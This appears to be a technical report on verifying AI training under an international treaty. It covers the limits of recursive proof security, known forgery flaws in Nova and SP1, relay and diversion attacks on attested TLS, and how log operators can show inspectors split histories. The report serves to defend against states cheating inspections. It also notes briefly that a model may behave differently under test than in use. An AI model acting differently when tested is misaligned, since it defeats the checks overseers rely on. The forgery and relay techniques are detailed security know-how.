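Even if every circuit is correct, the usual security proof covers only very short chains. It starts with a cheating Prover, modeled as a program of size n. Knowledge soundness guarantees that an Extractor of size n^c, for some constant c, can recover the data behind the final proof. That data includes the previous proof, so the Prover and Extractor together form a new program, of size about n^c, that produces the previous proof.

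This new program has an Extractor of its own, of size (n^c)^c = n^(c²). Repeating the argument through d levels gives an Extractor of size n^(c^d). With n = 2^20 and c = 2, it grows as follows:

| Depth d | Size of the Extractor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2^40 |
| 2 | 2^80 |
| 3 | 2^160 |
| 4 | 2^320 |
| 5 | 2^640 |

At depth 5, the exponent is 20 × 2^5 = 640. The security proof is supposed to show that anyone who could cheat the chain could also solve a problem researchers believe to be hard. But a program with 2^640 operations could solve that problem by brute force anyway, so the proof does not rule out cheating. In practice, designers often do not know c, because they assume the Extractor exists without constructing it.

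This is a failure of the proof technique. The calculation does not show how to forge anything, and a cheater never has to run the Extractor. Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi (2025), in *When Can We Incrementally Prove Computations of Arbitrary Depth?*, note that it is unclear whether the existing schemes are insecure at greater depth or researchers just lack a proof that they are secure.

*On the Security of Nova Recursive Proof System* (Lee and Seo, 2024) constructs an artificial scheme that meets the standard definition of security for short chains but whose proofs become easy to forge when the chain is long. Each practical scheme therefore needs its own argument that it stays secure over long chains.

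Campanelli and colleagues also proved that a scheme that loses its full security beyond a fixed depth cannot keep even weak security a little further on, so a designer cannot count on a gradual decline. But they gave a general method for boosting depth, which turns a scheme that is secure at depth d into one that is secure at depth d^ρ. With d = 10 and ρ = 3, for example, 10 steps become 1,000. The method can extend security from a constant depth to any polynomial depth with only a logarithmic overhead.

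### Making the chain shallower

Valiant's construction merges proofs in pairs instead of adding one link at a time. Whenever the Prover has two neighbouring proofs that cover the same number of steps, it merges them into one (Aldema Tshuva and Oshman, *Model-Generic Incrementally Verifiable Computation from Updatable BARGs*). After 1,000 steps, it holds six proofs, covering 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps.

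Such a tree covers 1,000 steps with about ten levels instead of 1,000, but ten levels still give an Extractor of size 2^20,480 in the example above. Wider trees are shallower. If each merger combines 32 proofs, two levels cover 1,024 steps and the Extractor's size falls to 2^80. But a million steps need four levels, which raise the size to 2^320, and every merger must verify 32 proofs. Bitansky and colleagues proved in general that computations of constant depth can represent paths of polynomial length, so long chains are possible in theory, but their result does not show which parameters to choose in practice.

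Some schemes have a built-in depth limit. *Accumulation Without Homomorphism* describes one that is sound only for a limited number of consecutive steps, which is still enough to build a form of proof-carrying data. A treaty using such a scheme would have to set the maximum depth and have the Verifier's software reject anything deeper.

### Extraction without rerunning the Prover

Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors*, avoid the growth altogether for some proof systems. They use an idealised model in which a Prover can compute a hash only by querying a random oracle. A straightline Extractor recovers the data from the finished proof and the list of the Prover's queries and their answers, without rerunning the Prover or inspecting its internals.

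The Extractor can use the same list to recover each step and the proof before it, working backward from the last step to the first. Each step adds to the Extractor's total work instead of raising it to a power.

Earlier analyses of this type treated every step as a separate opportunity to cheat, so they multiplied the error of one proof by the number of steps N. Chiesa and colleagues removed this factor. They run the cheating Prover once and follow the chain backwards until they find the first step that is wrong but has a valid proof. That proof is a forgery in the underlying system, so anyone who can cheat the chain can also forge a single proof, with at least the same probability. If one proof has an error of 2^−100, the bounds compare as follows:

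| Steps in the chain | Earlier bound | Bound of Chiesa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 2^−90 | 2^−100 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 2^−80 | 2^−100 |
| No fixed limit | No guarantee | 2^−100 |

An error of 2^−80 is already tiny, so for a million steps the improvement mainly allows proofs that take somewhat less computation. The improvement matters more when nobody knows the length of the chain in advance, as when a state keeps training the same model for years.

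It may seem odd that a million steps give a cheater no better chance than one, since 10,000 separate false statements do give a cheater more chances in a live protocol. The difference is that the error of 2^−100 already covers every hash the cheater computes. For one common family of hash-based systems, Chiesa and colleagues bound it by

q × κ + 4q² / 2^λ

Here q is the total number of hashes, κ is the error of the underlying interactive protocol, and λ is the length of the hash in bits. With q = 2^60, κ = 2^−160 and λ = 256, the first term is 2^−100 and the second is 2^−134. The bound is the same whether the cheater uses its 2^60 hashes on one step or spreads them over a million.

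### The hash function inside the circuit

This theorem does not apply directly to the hash-based systems in use. Each step has to prove that the previous proof is valid, and checking that proof involves computing hashes. The circuit for this check can contain a real hash function but not a random oracle, because a random oracle is not a program.

Valiant dealt with this by treating the hash function as an oracle in one part of the argument and as a circuit in another. He conjectured that the standard oracle model would not be enough, and Hall-Andersen and Nielsen proved that conjecture under mild extra assumptions.

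Chiesa and colleagues instead analyse a modified system that leaves the hash computations out of the circuit and attaches a list of them to the proof. The Verifier checks the list with the oracle. This system is impractical because its proofs grow with every step, but the theorem covers it. They then conjecture that attacks on the real, compact system are no more effective than attacks on the modified one. Because their bound for hash-based systems relies on this conjecture, it supports the current practice of choosing parameters as if for a single proof but does not prove it safe.

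The conjecture could fail if an attacker found a way to exploit the hash function's code. The forgery against GKR-based proofs did this with a circuit that could compute the hash. A recursive circuit has to compute the hash, so limiting its depth to prevent that computation isn't an option here. Kaizen also combines GKR-style proofs, so its circuits would need particularly careful review.

Other models let the circuit avoid computing the hash. In the signed oracle model of Chiesa and Tromer, the oracle signs each answer, and the circuit only has to verify the signature. *IVC in the Open-and-sign Random Oracle Model* (Maller, Mohnblatt and Zapico, 2025) extends this model and obtains security for chains of polynomial depth. A tamper-proof chip could perhaps act as the signing oracle, but anyone who extracted its key might be able to forge the chain.

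*On Composing AGM-Secure Functionalities with Cryptographic Proofs* (Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi, 2025) proves security at unbounded depth for systems based on elliptic curves. The proof uses the algebraic group model, the idealisation behind the UC proofs for Plonk and Marlin. The result covers Groth16 and Marlin, which Chiesa and colleagues' analysis does not. Lee and Seo used an extended version of the model to prove that Nova, a popular recursive system, is secure for chains of polynomial length.

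More conventional assumptions are enough for deterministic computations, in which the starting state and the inputs determine everything that follows. Aldema Tshuva and Oshman extended such results to server farms where no machine can store the whole computation. But their definition assumes that someone computes the digests of the starting state honestly, and they do not try to keep the data secret, so their result is not enough for a country proving facts about hidden weights.

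### Nova's false proof of 2^75 steps

The known breaks of recursive systems came from differences between the system researchers had analysed and the code people ran, not from nested extractors.

Nova folds the equations for each new step into a running summary, using a random combination, and proves only the final summary. The original paper described this with one elliptic curve, but the software alternated between circuits for two, because a circuit that works with the numbers of one curve can handle the points of the other much more efficiently. Nobody had proved this two-curve version secure.

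Nguyen, Boneh and Setty (2023), in *Revisiting the Nova Proof System on a Cycle of Curves*, forged a proof for 2^75 rounds of Minroot, a function designed to be slow to compute. The forgery took 116 milliseconds. Actually computing those rounds, at a billion per second, would take about 1.2 million years.

zkSecurity's *The zero-knowledge attack of the year might just have happened* (2023) explains the mistake. Each circuit produces an authentication tag, a hash of its results, which has to pass through the other circuit before the next step can check it. At the end, the Verifier should check both tags in the record of the last step. The software also accepted an unnecessary record from an earlier step, and checked one of the tags there instead. The final summary for one of the curves was therefore no longer tied to the last step.

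Nguyen and colleagues removed the extra record and proved the corrected system secure. The corrected system was also more efficient than the original. They also found that Nova's folding method is malleable, so someone who sees a proof of one statement can make a proof of a related statement at the same depth without knowing the secret data. As with Groth16, each proof would therefore have to identify the state and the session.

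### Two versions of the same verifier in SP1

SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine from the company Succinct, splits a long program into parts called shards. It proves each shard, and a recursive circuit then checks the shard proofs. The same check also exists as ordinary software. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-40323* (April 2026) described a flaw that affected only the circuit.

The check uses the heights of the tables that record a program's execution. As a simplified example, suppose two tables have 4 and 6 rows. One part of the check compares these heights with the Commitment. Another part uses running totals, here 4 and 10, to find where each table ends. The ordinary software calculates the totals from the heights, so they always agree, but the circuit took both from the Prover and never compared them. A cheating Prover could supply heights of 4 and 6 with totals of 6 and 10, and the circuit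 would read two rows of the second table as part of the first.

A participant in SP1's bug bounty programme found the flaw, which affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2. The fix recalculates the totals from the heights and compares them. Nobody demonstrated a complete forgery, because changing one table's layout also restricts the others, but the developers had not designed this restriction as a protection. Some of the tables describe the circuit's structure, so the flaw might have let a cheater misrepresent the program as well as its data. In AI verification, that would mean passing off one training program as another.

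An earlier flaw in version 3 of SP1 came from two errors together. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that SP1 did not properly check a list of proof components and did not always enforce a marker showing that a program had run to completion. In a training chain, the second error could let a partial run pass for a finished one. Succinct fixed both errors in version 4.

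### How much should one proof cover?

A Verifier who receives only the final proof depends entirely on the recursive circuit. In the running example, the Verifier can check much more than that. At Kaizen's speed, checking 1,000 proofs takes less than two minutes, and the files total 1.36 gigabytes. A run with a million steps could therefore use 1,000 chains of 1,000 steps each. The Verifier could check each chain's proof with ordinary software and compare the Commitments where the chains meet.

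The state could also keep the proofs of the individual steps. After the state had committed to the weights at every step, the Verifier would choose some steps at random and check their proofs directly. In the SP1 case, the ordinary software would have rejected a false shard proof that the circuit accepted. These spot checks would probably miss a handful of false steps among a million, but a state that used a flaw in the recursive circuit throughout a training run would risk being caught.

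## How can an attestation be tied to the right machine and the right statement?

In the running example, the Verifier relies on remote attestation for the data filter, which the training proofs do not cover. A genuine attestation report can still support a false conclusion if it comes from the wrong machine or concerns the wrong data. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that several products built on attestation, including AI services, could not reliably detect when a report came from the wrong machine.

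### What an attestation report contains

Formats differ between manufacturers, but these parts matter most to a Verifier:

| Part | Where it comes from | What the Verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The chip hashes the code it loads | It matches the approved program |
| Firmware version | The chip's firmware | It has no known serious flaws |
| Chip identifier | The chip | It belongs to a declared machine |
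| Nonce | The Verifier | It is the random number the Verifier just sent |
| Report data | The program inside the TEE | It matches a value that the Verifier can recompute |
| Signature | A key that only the chip should hold | The manufacturer has certified the key |

Many designs have no separate place for the nonce and include it in the report data.

The report data can tie a report to something else, such as a connection or a proof. But AMD's firmware signs whatever value the program supplies without interpreting it, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues note in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026). The signature therefore shows which program supplied the value, but not whether the value is true. To know what the value means, the Verifier has to read how the approved program computes it.

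Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how Cocos AI, a platform for computing on confidential data, used this field in early 2026:

1. The client sends a random 64-byte nonce in its opening message.
2. The program in the TEE generates a new key pair for this connection.
3. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and puts the 64-byte result in the report data.
4. The chip signs the report, and the program sends it to the client inside a certificate for the new key.
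5. The client recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and compares the other parts with its own policy.

The nonce prevents replay, in which an attacker presents an old report as new. Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, lost this protection because one of its protocols always used the same nonce. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-Q8W6-W55C-CCV5* (2026), an attacker with full control of a machine could collect valid reports, tamper with the machine, and then submit the earlier reports.

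### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A nonce alone does not prevent a relay attack. Suppose machine X runs unapproved code and machine Y runs the approved program. The Verifier connects to X, believing it to be Y, and sends a nonce. X forwards the nonce to Y, receives a genuine report and passes it to the Verifier. The report is new and its signature is valid, but the approved code is running on Y, while the Verifier is talking to X.

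A diversion attack sends the connection to a TEE that runs the approved program, but on a different machine from the one the Verifier meant to reach. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found this weakness in protocols that combine attestation with TLS. These protocols replaced the server certificate with an attestation report, so the client no longer verified the server's identity. An attacker could redirect the connection to any server that ran the same software in a TEE, so one compromised TEE could undermine all such connections.

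A state could use diversion to answer every inspection from one compliant machine. Inspectors could prevent this by recording the identifier of each declared chip during a visit and asking for a particular chip each time. But this would not stop a relay, in which the Verifier asks for Y and the state connects it to X, then forwards the request to Y. Y's report would still contain the right identifier.

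*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a proof that the attested machine belongs to a known organisation. This counters both attacks if the organisation is trustworthy and its premises keep physical attackers out. That may suit a company choosing a cloud provider, but in AI verification the organisation would be the Prover, the party being verified.

Relays can also work in the opposite direction, against a TEE that checks the software connecting to it. *PRA-TLS* (2026) considers a compromised client program that forwards the attestation request to a legitimate machine. Such an attack would matter if a state's TEE released sensitive results only to approved inspection software.

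### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

To stop a relay, the report has to contain something specific to the Verifier's own connection. In TLS 1.3, the client sends g^x, the server sends g^y, and both compute the shared secret g^xy. They derive further keys from this secret and from the messages they have exchanged so far. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, defined three goals. Each requires that the client and the machine that produced the report hold the same value:

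| Goal | Value that must match | What the value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The shared secret | g^x and g^y |
| G2 | The client's handshake key | The shared secret and both opening messages |
| G3 | The client's application key | The shared secret and all messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake |

A protocol that meets G3 also meets G2, and one that meets G2 also meets G1. In a relay, the client shares keys with the attacker, and the genuine machine has a separate connection with different keys, so the values do not match.

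The researchers tested seven choices for the report data with ProVerif, a tool that analyses a formal model of a protocol. All seven belong to designs that produce the report during the TLS handshake. The results below come from Sardar (2026), *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, an August version of the document by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues. The products come from the September version, except for Meta's original design, which Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet list under the first mechanism. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets internet standards.

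| Report data | Used by | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI, original design | No | No | No |
| 2. Separate attestation nonce | – | No | No | No |
| 3. Early exporter | – | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Server's public key | – | No | No | No |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design | No | No | No |
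| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft | Yes | No | No |
| Proposed repair | – | Yes | Yes | No |

The early exporter is a value that TLS derives from the client's opening message. In March, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported that no mechanism met even G1. The later table is more favourable to the three mechanisms that use this exporter, but all seven still allow relay attacks.

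If the report data contain only a nonce, the attacker just has to forward messages. If they also contain the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. The analysis assumes that this key can leak after the program generates it, but that the chip's own signing key stays safe. Against Cocos AI, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker forwards the client's opening message to the genuine program and receives its certificate and report.
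2. The attacker obtains the private key that matches the certificate.
3. It sends the client its own g^y and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
4. All the client's checks pass, and the client sends its confidential data to the attacker.

The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists physical access and side-channel attacks among the ways to extract the key. Software may also share the key with another service. Weak random numbers could let an attacker guess the key. Sardar and colleagues point to certain AMD processors that could return poor random values while signalling success, though they do not claim this affected any particular attestation product.

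Miladinovic and colleagues reply that their protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside the TEE, but accept that it should not depend on that assumption alone. The assumption may be reasonable for a cloud customer. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and describes the attack as complex and requiring local access. A state inspected in its own data centre already has local access, and may have years to develop the attack.

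### Disclosure and response

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor on 7 October 2025 and informed the IETF on 11 January 2026. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem on 27 February, and the flaw was catalogued as CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March. The full paper passed peer review for ESORICS, a European security conference held in September. Trail of Bits, a security firm, had missed the attack in an earlier review of Meta's system.

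The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its prototype on 22 July, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory a week later. On 4 September, another company, Privasys, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues found in their September analysis that Contrast and Meta's AI were still vulnerable.

### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers' proposed repair keeps the report inside the handshake but changes the message in which the server signs the handshake, so that the report depends on the handshake key. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes a similar level of protection in version 0.9.0 of its product. Tying the report to the handshake key meets G2, but that key protects only the client's last handshake message. A different key, the application key, protects the data that the client wants to keep secret.

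Meeting G3 during the handshake creates a circular dependency. The application key depends on all the server's handshake messages, including the certificate that carries the report, so the report would have to contain a value that depends on the report itself. Sardar and colleagues say only that G3 may be impossible to meet during the handshake without further assumptions.

Attestation after the handshake avoids the circle. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, proposes that the client send a nonce n over the finished connection. The program then computes

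E = Exporter(n), report data = Hash(public key, E)

The exporter is a standard TLS function that derives a value, E, from the secrets of a single connection once its handshake is complete. If an attacker relays the request over a separate connection to the genuine machine, that machine computes a different E and the client rejects the report. The attacker cannot make the approved program put the client's E in the report, because the program uses only the E from its own connection. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach (*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*).

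Miladinovic and colleagues mention the drawback that data can start flowing before the client has checked the report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes software that prevents this during an ordinary handshake. It holds back the client's last handshake message and all application data until it has verified a report about the server's g^y.

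Such arrangements don't help if the attacker can read the connection's secrets inside the TEE. A state that extracted the chip's signing key could also sign any report.

### Is the hardware at fault?

Steve Van Lare (2026), an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative to these protocols, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in how they tie a report to a connection, and that the hardware still works. He recommends attesting each TEE before any connection exists, giving a shared secret only to the TEEs that pass, and building the connection from that secret.

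The fault does seem to lie in the protocol, since the analysis assumes sound hardware. That helps a treaty, because two states can replace a faulty protocol much more easily than a faulty chip. But the proposed fix raises the same problem at an earlier step, because the shared secret has to reach the TEE, probably in encrypted form, and the sender must know that the decryption key belongs to the attested machine. If that key leaks, an impostor receives the secret.

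The severity scores that Sardar and colleagues compare are not enough to support their claim that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Their list gives no score to two hardware attacks, TEE.fail and wiretap.fail. Severity scores are also weak evidence of which attack a state with its own laboratory would find easiest.

The dispute has continued within the IETF. The original draft specified attestation during the handshake, and its authors withdrew it on 23 July. A successor changes the report data and adds attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that the new report data still includes no secret shared by client and server, so it does not stop relays. Attestation after the handshake might stop them, but if it does, Sardar and colleagues see no need for attestation during the handshake as well. They know of no security property that combining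 the two adds to attestation after the handshake alone.

The finders' own document is an Internet-Draft, which the IETF treats as work in progress, and it presents their side. Sardar also co-wrote the competing proposal for attestation after the handshake. The vendors' advisories are good evidence that the relay attack is real, but the broader claim that developers should abandon attestation during the handshake has less independent support.

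### One hash for the report and the proof

Even with a secure connection to the right machine, the state can filter one dataset and train on another, which is the throwaway-dataset cheat. To prevent this, the attestation report must refer to the same data as the training proof, as in the following illustrative design.

Suppose the training run is over and the state has one recursive proof for all of it. A program in the TEE reads the training data, checks that everything passes the filter, and computes the Commitment to the data. It then loads the finished weights, gives the model a safety test, and computes the Commitment to the weights. The program chooses the test to suit the training circuit. If the data and the model both pass, it puts this value in the report data:

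h = SHA3-512(label, v, c, x, m, n, ℓ)

The label marks the message as this kind of statement, to provide domain separation. The result is 64 bytes long, like the value Cocos AI used. The Verifier recomputes h, compares it with the report, and checks the proof against the same values. Leaving out any of the other fields lets the state make a substitution after the chip has signed:

| Field | Content | What the state could substitute without it |
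|---|---|---|
| v | Version of the proof system | A proof in an older version that the state has since learned to forge |
| c | Digest of the training circuit | A proof about a large model's training program, after the TEE has given the lighter test meant for small models |
| x | Public inputs, including the Commitments to the starting weights and the data | A proof about unfiltered data |
| m | Commitment to the finished weights | A proof about a model that never took the test |
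| n | The Verifier's nonce | A report from an earlier session or a private trial |
| ℓ | Latest digest of the log | A log that the state rewrote after the test |

Including v stops the state from pairing a forged proof with a report it filed years ago with a sound proof. The Verifier still needs its list of accepted versions.

The program should include the nonce in the hash and also use it to choose the safety test's questions, so that every run in the same session gives the same test. If the program picked the questions at random, the state could rerun the test in private until a dangerous model passed, as it could with spot checks drawn from a hash. Any other randomness, such as in how the model generates its answers, should also come from the nonce.

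The program must compute the Commitments to the data and the finished weights itself. If it copied them from outside the TEE, the state could have it filter a throwaway dataset and sign the Commitment to the real one. The program has no independent view of the log, so it can only copy the log digest, and the Verifier has to compare that digest with its own copy.

The encoding must also be unambiguous. If the program joined the fields together directly, "12" followed by "3" would give the same string as "1" followed by "23". Giving each field a fixed length prevents this. The Verifier's software must also reject reports with empty or missing report data, because accepting them would make the hash useless. In August 2026, Cocos AI published an advisory for a flaw that let its software accept such reports from AMD chips.

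With this hash, relaying a report does little harm. The report concerns particular data and weights, so any approved chip can produce it and anyone can deliver it. The machine and the connection still matter when the claim is about the machine itself (for example, that a particular chip is running approved code now). They also matter when the Verifier sends secrets, such as unpublished test questions, into the TEE. In both cases, the Verifier should check the chip identifier, and the program should add the connection's exporter value E to the hash.

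### What the combined statement leaves out

The program in the TEE reads whatever files the state gives it. The Commitments in the proof expose a swap of the training data or the weights, but other inputs have no such check. If the filter accepts documents labelled as public web text, the state can put that label on forbidden documents, and both the report and the proof will still be valid. The state can also falsify power readings or chip counts that reach the program through equipment it controls. To check these inputs, the Verifier would need separate evidence, such as readings from its own sensors or samples of the raw data.

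The measurement covers the code the chip loaded at startup, so it stays the same if an attacker later takes over the program through a bug. The approved program therefore has to be small enough for both states to examine closely, which is easier for a data filter than for a complete system that runs large models.

A test result also depends on the quality of the test. The commercial AI products in the relay analysis use attestation mainly to show which software handles a client's data. Attesting to an audit of a model requires the two states to agree on a program that measures the property they care about, and a model may behave differently under test than in use. Sardar and colleagues point out that attestation can provide evidence of an AI agent's technical state but does not establish who is responsible for its actions or whether anyone can still intervene.

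The statement also does not show which model the state runs afterwards. The state could pass the test with one model and deploy another, or train a second model on machines it never declared. The Verifier can check a deployed model by requiring a proof of inference against the same Commitment m. It needs other methods to find undeclared machines, because it cannot request a report from a machine it does not know about.

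## Can a log show different histories to different inspectors?

A log's operator can give two inspectors different versions of the log, and every check that each inspector makes alone will pass. Checking the log digest in an attestation report against the Verifier's own copy therefore gives little assurance if other inspectors hold different copies. In AI verification, the operator may well be the inspected state or an organisation that the state can pressure.

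### Eight entries in a tree

Most public logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, in which every hash covers the two hashes below it. For a log with eight entries, let a to h be the hashes of the single entries, let ab be the hash of a and b together, and so on:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | abcdefgh |
| Fours | abcd, efgh |
| Pairs | ab, cd, ef, gh |
| Single entries | a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h |

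The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is the log head.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the operator sends d, ab and efgh. The inspector hashes the entry to get c, then computes cd, abcd and the root, and compares it with the signed root. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

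A consistency proof shows that a newer tree extends an older one. Suppose an inspector saved the head when the log had six entries, so the root was the hash of abcd and ef. The operator now sends abcd, ef and gh. The inspector first combines abcd with ef and checks that this gives the saved root. Then it combines ef with gh, adds abcd, and checks that this gives the new root. If the operator had since changed entry 2, abcd would be different and the first check would fail.

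### Two histories that both pass

Two inspectors, X and Y, both save the head at six entries. The operator then writes two versions of entry 7, with hashes g and g*, and shows one to each inspector:

| | Inspector X | Inspector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 7 | Commitment to the weights of one model | Commitment to the weights of another |
| Consistency proof | abcd, ef, gh | abcd, ef, g*h |
| Inclusion proof for entry 7 | h, ef, abcd | h, ef, abcd |
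| Result | Both proofs pass | Both proofs pass |

The two inclusion proofs are identical because they contain only the hashes around entry 7. Treitz (2026) explains in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that an append-only check compares an inspector's view of the log only with that inspector's earlier views.

The operator can't undo the split, though. It can add the same ninth entry to both versions, but the roots will never match again, because that would require two different inputs with the same hash. Moving X onto Y's version would require a consistency proof from X's saved head, and none exists. Under this guarantee, which computer scientists call fork consistency, an operator that has separated two readers can never rejoin them unnoticed. It has to maintain both histories for as long as both inspectors keep checking, and a single comparison, even years later,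 will expose the split.

This relies on each inspector keeping the last head it saw. If an inspectorate replaces its staff or equipment and loses the saved head, the operator can show the replacements the other version of the log without their noticing.

### Comparing log heads

Inspectors can detect different histories by exchanging the heads they receive, which engineers call gossip. A head is tiny and reveals no weights or data, only how many entries the log had at a given time. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove to anyone that the operator cheated, as long as no other component could have signed them with the operator's key. If the numbers differ, an inspector who has downloaded all the entries can recompute the root for the number of entries in the other inspector's head and check that it matches.

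Certificate Transparency is the largest test of such logs. Websites identify themselves with certificates from certificate authorities, and some authorities have issued certificates to people who didn't own the site. Certificate Transparency requires authorities to record what they issue in public logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never asked for. Rogue certificates issued by Symantec were discovered this way.

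Gossip never became part of Certificate Transparency in practice. Treitz notes that browsers have no standard way to talk to each other and often sit behind home routers and firewalls. An earlier scheme relayed log heads through websites, but it relied on a feature that is now obsolete. No browser that Treitz examined checks whether a certificate is in a log, partly because asking would reveal which site the user is visiting. Browsers instead accept a certificate if two log operators, from a pool of seven or eight, have signed promises to add it, typically within 24 hours. Two dishonest operators working with a dishonest certificate authority could therefore deceive a browser.

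Chrome adds spot checks, in which some users' browsers send Google a random sample of certificates and promises to look for in the logs. If each false certificate has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, an attacker who uses 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of being caught, but one who uses a single certificate against a single target will probably escape. A treaty has few inspectors and each is a valuable target, so the inspectors should check every head.

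Treitz also finds that comparing heads exposes a log operator who shows two histories but doesn't reveal whether a certificate authority cheated, because the heads don't contain the certificates. Google's spot checks can identify both. Two conflicting heads from a training log would likewise prove that someone had falsified the log, but not that any training run had broken the rules. If a neutral body operated the log, the state could blame that body, so it seems simpler to have each state operate its own log and to make showing two histories a violation in itself.

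*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, but Treitz knows of no implementation that has adopted it. Key transparency applies the same idea to the encryption keys of messaging users, and the IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) was still a draft in February. *Fortress* (2026) proposes detecting split views through the contacts people already have in a messaging system, instead of a trusted bulletin board or a separate gossip network. Rival inspectorates have few such contacts, and a state could forbid its own auditors from talking to foreigners.

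### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that cosigns log heads. According to the specification *tlog witness*, the log submits each new head with a consistency proof from an earlier one, and the witness returns a cosignature. An honest witness remembers the last head it signed and signs only heads that extend it. It doesn't need to read or store the entries, so one witness can serve many logs. Under a companion specification, *tlog cosignature*, readers check for a quorum of cosignatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

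Sigsum, a log design for signed data, has witness cosigning built in. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains that each reader has a policy listing the public keys of logs and witnesses and the number of cosignatures required. The proof includes the cosignatures, so a reader can check them without contacting anyone else. That would suit inspection equipment that a state refuses to connect to a network.

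Public witness networks are still young. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* described a plan to start a global network with a device called the ArmoredWitness. Several organisations now run witnesses, many of them for testing:

- transparency.dev lists staging witnesses, which are for trials before full service, and was still preparing a production witness.
- IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness, which it promises to support until December 2029, and a staging witness.
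- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness has decent odds of encountering bugs and that nobody is on call to fix it.

The Geomys witness also runs in the same process as some of the company's own staging logs. For those logs, its cosignature adds little protection, because anyone who took over the process would control both the log and the witness.

### Five dishonest witnesses out of nine

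Suppose there are n witnesses, and inspectors accept a head only if at least t of them have cosigned it. Two conflicting heads need at least 2t cosignatures in total. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2t − n must have cosigned both heads, which an honest witness never does. For n = 9 and t = 7, a split view therefore needs at least 14 − 9 = 5 dishonest witnesses.

If the cheating state's bloc supplies four of the nine witnesses, the state needs to compromise only one neutral witness, and the least secure one will do. It then controls five. It sends one head to two of the honest witnesses and a conflicting head to the other two. Each head collects the seven valid cosignatures that the seven-of-nine rule requires, even though all four honest witnesses have followed the rules.

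A higher threshold makes a split harder but also makes it easier to stop the log by refusing to sign:

| Cosignatures required (of 9) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals needed to stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The bloc's four witnesses can already stop the log at a threshold of seven. A threshold of eight looks better for a treaty that can deal with refusals quickly, because a split log may go unnoticed while everyone notices a stopped one. Giving the bloc fewer seats would also help.

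The rival state can also get an assurance that doesn't depend on the number of honest witnesses. If every head needs a signature from the rival's own witness as well as those of the quorum, nobody can create a split view without compromising that witness. The rival could then stop the log by withholding its signature, though it has little reason to obstruct an inspection it asked for.

All these figures assume that the inspectors use the same list of witnesses. Suppose X and Y each require signatures from seven of nine witnesses, but their lists have only five witnesses in common. The two lists then contain 13 different witnesses, and the inspectors need 14 signatures between them, so as few as one witness may sign for both. If that witness is dishonest, the log can show X and Y different histories. A new witness is another weak point, because it has no earlier head to compare and has to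 accept the first one it sees. The outgoing witness should give its replacement the last head it signed.

### Two records of one training run

The state in the running example could train a model on forbidden data. Its domestic safety auditor needs an accurate record to approve the model for use, so the state would show the auditor the real run. It would show the treaty body a compliant run of a weaker model. Each log would contain 1,001 Commitments to checkpoints and 1,000 valid proofs.

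The witnesses prevent this if the auditor is honest and insists on cosigned heads. A complicit auditor can accept a record without any cosignatures, and the second log is then just a private file. The treaty body and every other honest inspector who checks for cosignatures still see the same history, so the state can't show the compliant run to one of them and a different run to another.

Inspectors also have to distinguish a forked log from a forked training run. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable records of conversations with language models, has a similar problem because users may legitimately branch a conversation. Developers likewise restart training from an old checkpoint after a failure, or train several models from the same one. A treaty could allow this if the state records each branch as a new entry in a single log and names the checkpoint it started from.

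The state can fork a history without help from the log's operator by rolling back a TEE, the same method that could reset a compute counter. Suppose a program in the TEE signs each new checkpoint together with a hash of the previous record. After the program signs an honest checkpoint 501, the state can restore the copy it saved at checkpoint 500 and have that copy sign a different checkpoint 501.

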